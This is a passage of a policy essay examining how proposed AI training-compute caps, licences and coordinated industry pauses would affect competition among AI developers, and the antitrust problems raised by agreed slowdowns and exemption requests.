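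Licences and caps also burden companies differently. Suppose that applying for a training licence costs $2 million, an invented figure. At MIRI's rate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a run just above ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10^25 costs $10 million, so the application adds 20% to the cost. It adds 0.4% to the cost of a run the size of Grok 4's. The licence would burden companies trying to catch up with the leaders most, as the capture theory predicts. A strict cap would take away one of the leaders' main advantages, their ability to spend more on compute than anyone else.

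### Who gains when nobody may train another large model

The objection that a cap would freeze the current ranking of AI companies applies best to MIRI's draft agreement. Companies could keep selling existing models trained with more than the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but nobody could train a replacement.

Fishing quotas have caused the same problem. When Iceland limited its cod catch in 1984, it divided the quota mainly by each boat's past catch. Owners of the boats that had caught the most received a valuable right for free, and newcomers later had to buy quota from them. A newcomer to AI would be worse off, because it could buy an old model, or the company that owned it, but not the right to train a new one.

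The owners' prices would depend on what alternatives customers have. Suppose a customer values a job at $10 if the best private model does it and at $7 if the best published model does, and either model costs $1 to run. Anyone can offer the published model, so competition pushes its price down to about $1, which leaves the customer $6 better off. The private model's owner has to leave the customer at least as well off, so it can charge up to $4 and make a profit of $3. If two companies own equally good private models, competition between them pushes that profit towards zero. A single leader could keep making the $3 for decades under a cap, because the cap would stop rivals from training the better model they would otherwise soon produce.

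The exemption for existing models would also encourage developers to rush to train models before the cap took effect. If governments announced the agreement 90 days in advance, the New Carlisle data centre could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, five thousand times the cap, and its users could keep the resulting models. Negotiators could prevent this by exempting only models that developers had finished before the announcement.

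The effects look quite different under the higher cap that ControlAI and Aguirre proposed.

| Group | Cap of 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large models | Keep their models but cannot train successors | Can grow until they reach the cap |
| Open-weight developers | Cannot replace their best models | Can train larger models than any known in 2025 |
| New entrants | Can train a model costing about $1 million, using approved methods | Can catch up if they have about $1 billion |
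| Chipmakers | Lose most sales for large training runs | Keep most sales at first |
| Countries outside the US and China | Depend on models that already exist | Can still build frontier models |

Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters, would be among the first the cap affects, since MIRI's two examples of models just above it, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are both open-weight. However, published models might gain users, because any company could adapt them. The limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, costs about $100,000 to reach and is the same for a start-up as for OpenAI, so the largest companies could no longer outspend everyone else on improving a model.

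MIRI's research ban would hurt new entrants beyond the effect of the cap itself. A company with less money usually competes by finding a more efficient method, as DeepSeek did, and the ban would largely rule that out. ControlAI's and Aguirre's plans would leave much more room to compete this way.

Chipmakers could still sell chips for running existing models, but MIRI's proposed restrictions on chip research would give customers little reason to upgrade. The same restrictions would protect Nvidia, the market leader, from a rival with a better design.

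Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a country that had no large model at the start could not train one later. Scher and colleagues would offer such countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would also consider giving seats on the agreement's Executive Council to states with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands and South Korea would be obvious candidates because of their chip industries. Taiwan has at least as much leverage, but it is hard to imagine China accepting it as a member.

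Supporters of a cap can reply that it would stop the leaders' next models first and leave smaller developers free to continue. This is a good reply for a cap of 10^27 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a company that has just trained a model the size of Grok 4 reaches the cap in about five months, while a company that has just trained a 10^25 FLOP model takes nearly three years. The leader would keep its customers, private data and unpublished methods, but it could no longer stay ahead by training a bigger model.

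The reply is much weaker for MIRI's cap. Even a training run costing little more than $10,000 would need approval, and the leaders' existing models would remain far better than anything a newcomer could train from scratch. A government could tax the owners' extra profits, as Iceland has taxed fishing quotas since 2004, but the ranking of developers would stay roughly the same.

### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

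Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification. An agreement between competitors to limit their output is a classic example, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks very much like one.

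Safety may not be a defence even under the gentler test. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to work that endangered the public. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company could not count on that.

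The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The table gives Felstead's assessment of three versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Main weakness or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Any company can carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
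| Companies formally agree to pause | High | A court may condemn it without considering safety |

In the simple race described at the start, a company stops only when it is confident that the others will too. Promises, inspections and penalties would give companies that confidence and make a pause hold, but they would also be the best evidence that the companies had made an agreement. Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from arranging them in private.

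Competition authorities have acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which made the public less safe, a pause on dangerous AI would aim to protect people. But the cases show that restraining innovation can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price, and that American approval of a pause would not make it legal in Europe.

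### The September slowdown and the request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated this objection when he called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and asked the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through Amodei's essay and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day as the essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

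The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case looks weak if it rests only on the published statements, because American courts require more than similar behaviour to infer an agreement, and the replies named no date, model or amount of compute.

Even a weak case can make companies cautious, because a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers paying $20 a month lost 10% of the value for a year, the damages would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that antitrust risk could deter even joint safety tests and information sharing.

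*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in a draft of the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is more than Amodei's essay had asked for. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

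The response in Washington was hostile. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect their position from rivals. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and frequent critic of the technology industry, told a Senate hearing that he would never agree to such an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse, but also proposed a way for the companies to hold safety talks.

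Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption would let the leading companies discuss their plans while regulation raised costs for everyone else. But a statutory cap doesn't require an exemption, and a cap alone would not let the companies coordinate beyond what the law ordered.

Antitrust experts objected more to an exemption than to cooperation. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from specialists with a range of political views. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the best policy was for government to regulate AI in advance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the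 argument over a waiver suggests.

Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letter would give them some reassurance, but subscribers and state governments could still sue. The Defense Production Act has offered stronger protection. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used it to give companies an antitrust defence when they coordinated medical supplies under federal supervision.

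### A limit that comes from the law

If Congress prohibited training above 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, companies that stopped there would be obeying the law, and Felstead says the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Similarly, boat owners who privately agree to catch less cod are running a cartel, but they can all obey a government quota. They can also lobby for the quota together, because American courts generally protect joint requests to government from antitrust claims. A treaty would normally apply to companies through national laws, so the result would be the same.

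Some of the proposed steps fall short of a law, so they may not fully answer the antitrust objection. Aguirre's plan begins with the US executive branch asking companies not to exceed 10^27 FLOP. A company that complied on its own would be fairly safe from antitrust liability, but if several agreed with each other to comply, the request might not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Aguirre would make the limit compulsory within about a year, which would reduce this risk.

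Who sets the cap also matters. In 2015 the court allowed a case against a North Carolina dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening services out of the market. The state had created the board but did not actively supervise it. A state that let AI companies choose their own compute limit could face the same difficulty. Huamani reports that Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises that body and must approve most of its rules. An AI version that set binding limits would need a similar supervisor.

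### How often critics have meant a cap

Most of the best-known charges of anticompetitive conduct have been about licences, safety tests, private agreements or antitrust exemptions, and few have been about a compute cap. Even the six-month pause that Ng called anticompetitive had no FLOP limit.

This is a small selection of prominent critics, so it can't show how often others have made the charge against a cap. Their focus on other measures is also not evidence for the merits of caps, because legislators were considering licences, tests and exemptions while no government was close to adopting a cap. Companies and their critics therefore had little reason to fight over one. If a government proposed MIRI's cap, open-weight developers would probably object immediately to the exemption for existing models, with some justification.

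### Limiting competition on purpose

Proponents can answer the wider objection by saying that a cap is supposed to limit competition at the frontier, because they think that competition is what makes AI dangerous. Competition usually serves the public because companies win customers by offering something better or cheaper. But in a race to build superintelligence, the company and its customers would get the benefits while everyone else shared the risk. Companies could still compete on price, reliability and applications below the cap.

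This is a good answer if the danger is real, but the cap would still have substantial drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead.

Some of the lost investment would be very visible. The data centre at New Carlisle could finish the largest training run that MIRI would permit in about 24 minutes. Its owners could still use it to run existing models, but investors who had paid for the chance to train much better ones would lose a great deal.

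The lost benefits are harder to value. Suppose a cap reduces world output by 2% in the first year, 4% in the second, and so on up to 20% in the tenth. The total loss is 1.1 years of output. If extinction would destroy at least 50 years of output, the cap is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 2.2 percentage points. Someone who starts from the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues use could easily expect a reduction of that size, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could not. The calculation leaves out people who might die of diseases that better AI would have cured, and everyone who would live after those 50 years.

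### The power to grant exceptions

A cap also gives power to whoever can grant exceptions to it. Unlike an ordinary licence, which competitors may also be able to get, an exception to a strict cap could make one company the only legal supplier of a much better model. If the model would earn an extra $5 billion, the company could spend almost that much on lobbying for the exception and still profit.

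Favouritism in granting exceptions is a realistic worry. The economists Veljko Fotak, Grace Lee and colleagues studied requests for exemptions from President Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to win an exemption, while those that had donated to Democrats were less likely. An exception to a compute cap could be worth far more than a tariff exemption, and the applicants would be fewer and richer.

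Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese vetoes over exceptions would make it hard for either government to favour its own companies outright, but would encourage trades. The United States could approve a Chinese company's project in return for China's approval of an American one, and companies from other countries would have nobody to represent them. The larger council in the book's treaty would give more countries a say, but it would also give companies more officials to lobby.

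MAGIC, the joint laboratory proposed in 2023, would have been the largest exception to a cap, with a legal monopoly on frontier models. No private company would have collected the profits, but countries outside it would have depended on its members for access.

Governments could limit this power by publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision, and by requiring anyone who trained a model under an exception to license it to competitors at a regulated price. They could also refuse all exceptions. Companies could then lobby only for a higher cap, which would apply to their competitors too. But refusing all exceptions would also block a medical model above the cap, even if everyone agreed it was safe.
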